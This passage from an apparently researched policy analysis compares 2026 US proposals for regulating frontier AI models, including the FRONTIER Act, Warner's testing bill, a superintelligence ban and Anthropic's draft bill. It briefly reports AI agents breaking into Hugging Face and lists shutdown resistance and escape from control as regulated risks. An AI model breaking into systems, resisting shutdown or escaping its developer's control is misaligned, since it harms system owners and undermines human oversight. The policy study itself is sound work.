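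The timing supports this argument, and a company that has just seen a rival lose its product has a strong reason to agree to a request. But OpenAI did not say it was acting out of fear, and it described its talks with the government as ongoing. It may have delayed the launch partly because it shared the government's concerns. The order also did not create the power Commerce used, which came from existing export law, although that law's reach over models on American servers is disputed.

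Under the framework's formal license, a developer would have known that it had to apply and that officials could consider only four kinds of risk. In June 2026, by contrast, the government could restrict a model without a public standard, a deadline or a settled procedure for appeals. Developers might have been able to ignore a request and release a model anyway, but they could not know the consequences in advance.

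The Center for American Progress objects mainly to secret, unchecked power. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it worries that an administration could use this power to play favorites, for example by naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict models temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

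Trump argued in September that no such law was needed. He said existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the safety provisions of the June draft as a separate bill on 23 July 2026. (The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to June, when the discussion draft came out.) The bill added a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

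The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how an order would work:

1. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
2. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.
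3. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime. If uninterrupted, a provisional order and the first final order would together stop a model for at most 135 days.

A developer could release a model without a waiting period, as long as it published a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time of deployment. The government would step in only if it found an imminent danger. This is a much weaker check on ordinary releases than the framework's license, but a stronger one inside the company, because an emergency order could cover development and internal use as well as deployment. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been a reportable loss of control, though it is doubtful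 that the risk was large enough for an emergency order.

The order would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make the June controls harder to repeat, but perhaps not impossible, since an official might use export law and cite a different reason.

#### Coverage and the baseline

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as for the original training run. This partly settles which computation counts toward the threshold, a question the framework left open. The bill would let Commerce raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If MIRI is right that developers need less computation each year for the same ability, the threshold would need to fall over time to keep covering equally capable models.

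The bill's heaviest duties would fall on "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed private assessor. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, the assessor would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. A company that spent less would not need an assessor, even if its model were equally dangerous. The text sets obligations mainly by computation, revenue and spending, although Saxena wrote that it sets them according to what a system can do.

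The bill has a better baseline than S. 5616 for judging whether a model's output counts as dangerous help. Output does not count if people can find substantially similar information in a public source "other than a foundation model". A stronger model's output is therefore not exempt just because a weaker chatbot gives a similar answer, as it could have been under S. 5616.

Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a test the framework did not include. This test would be difficult to apply because an assessor might have to weigh thousands of likely medical benefits against a very small chance of a pandemic, and two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

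#### Two other bills from July

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed mandatory testing before deployment, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). His Secure A.I. Development Act would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before releasing it commercially, or pay at least $100,000 for each day it stayed available. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) sets no compute threshold and defines a frontier model by how well it performs, or could be modified to perform, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. This definition avoids the problem of falling training costs, but a developer might not know whether its model was covered until it had trained and tested it.

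Crowell & Moring lists a different Warner bill, the SAFE AI Act, under frontier model safety. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes that bill as a response to AI-generated sexual abuse material.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, so the power would apply after harm had begun.

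### The Senate talks of autumn 2026

By September, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz were discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No text had been published, and the details came from Reuters, whose sources were Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

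Developers would have a "duty of care" requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Reuters could not determine which steps would count as reasonable. The Secretary of Commerce could demand proof and send government auditors to test products. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

There was still no agreement on who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said he was working with her and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. This was a considerable change from 2024, when he opposed even the Cantwell–Young bill and its voluntary standards. But he blocked a separate bill that would have given an AI Safety Board access to models 45 days before release.

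On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. The House was about to leave until after the elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson had said that AI legislation could not be rushed, according to WLRN.

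### A ban, a judge and a deadline

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the strictest proposal in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. The act would revive the framework's basic idea that developers need federal approval to proceed, and apply it much earlier, to development.

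How much the ban covers depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring lists the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down, among other criteria. If meeting one criterion were enough, some existing systems might already qualify, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The ban would cover far fewer systems if they had to meet all the criteria.

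Anthropic's draft bill, which the company shared privately with members of Congress, would give the government much less power. Commerce could stop a model only with an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would report imminent risks to Commerce within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act.

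The two plans differ mainly in when a judge would review the decision to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model could stay available while Commerce made its case. Requiring a judge's prior approval would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but even a few days' delay could be harmful if the model was attacking computers or the developer was about to publish its weights.

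In June, Anthropic had proposed a stronger plan, which Khan describes as a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. The company published it two days before Commerce applied export controls to its models. The controls may have made Anthropic more cautious about giving officials discretion, though Baker Botts gives no reason for the change. The company would also benefit commercially from a law that stopped other agencies from suspending its products.

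OpenAI's June blueprint would not let the government block a model's release. CAISI would have to evaluate models first, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. S. 5616 had a similar weakness, but its Under Secretary could prohibit a model if the review finished in time.

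### The proposals compared

The table leaves out the company blueprints of June 2026 and bills that would act only after a disaster.

| Proposal | Deciding body | Trigger | Risks covered | Power over release | Waiting period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, April 2024 | One of four candidates | Above 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or built for a listed field | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | License required | Until licensed, with no deadline | Revised as S. 5616 |
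| S. 5616, December 2024 | Safety Review Office in Commerce | The same threshold, somewhat broader fields, and US users | The same four and radiological | May prohibit deployment | 90-day review, but no express duty to wait | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, September 2025 | Energy | Above 10^26 operations | Weapons, infrastructure, loss of control, scheming, civil liberties, markets | No release without taking part; no pass mark | None stated | No action listed after referral |
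| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Licensed private auditors, with CAISI as evaluator | Above 10^26 operations, and company revenue above $50 million | Weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, loss of control | No section on stopping a release | None apparent | Authors split it into separate bills |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Director of the NSA | Classified cyber test | Cyber | None; disclaims licensing | Up to 30 days before release to partners, voluntary | Signed 2 June |
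| Export controls, June 2026 | Commerce | Case by case | No public list | License for foreign users | None fixed | Applied to two models; one returned to the public after 18 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Above 10^26 operations, and an imminent catastrophic risk | Weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, loss of control | Temporary suspension or restriction | None | In House committee; Trahan is reworking it |
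| Warner bill, July 2026 | Risk Board at NIST; access for the NSA | Dangerous capabilities | National and economic security, public health and safety | Fines for withholding access | 21 days | Introduced |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Commerce and the federal courts | Most advanced models | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear | May block release | Unsettled | No text by mid-September |
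| Sanders–Casar, September 2026 | New federal agency | Superintelligence and advanced development | Broad | Ban; authorization for other advanced AI | Until the agency exists | Introduced |
| Anthropic draft, autumn 2026 | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Very large models from the biggest developers, and a near-term risk | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | Court order halting the model | None reported | Private draft |

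Commerce has a leading role in more of these plans than any other department. But among the later proposals, only the Sanders–Casar bill follows the framework in making developers wait for approval.

### The outlook for the 120th Congress

Any of these bills still pending will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. But according to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

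In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, separate from Warner's bill of the same name. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans to propose banning models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. More than two dozen members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

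Democrats will decide which of these bills get hearings, but their likely committee leaders' priorities differ. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has a framework that calls for prompt reporting of safety incidents, while Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, wants mandatory testing before release. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

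An emergency power for the Commerce Department, subject to court review, looks like the most likely compromise. The FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties, the Senate negotiators were discussing a similar power, and Anthropic accepts a weaker version. A general release license has much less visible support.

Getting enough votes is still a problem. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that normally end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, as his September remarks suggest he might, an override with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, or about 31 and 11 Republicans. Thune said in September that Congress could put guardrails around the most consequential threats without hurting the country in the AI race, so some Republican votes are plausible,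 but it would be much harder to get eleven Republican senators to vote against their own president.
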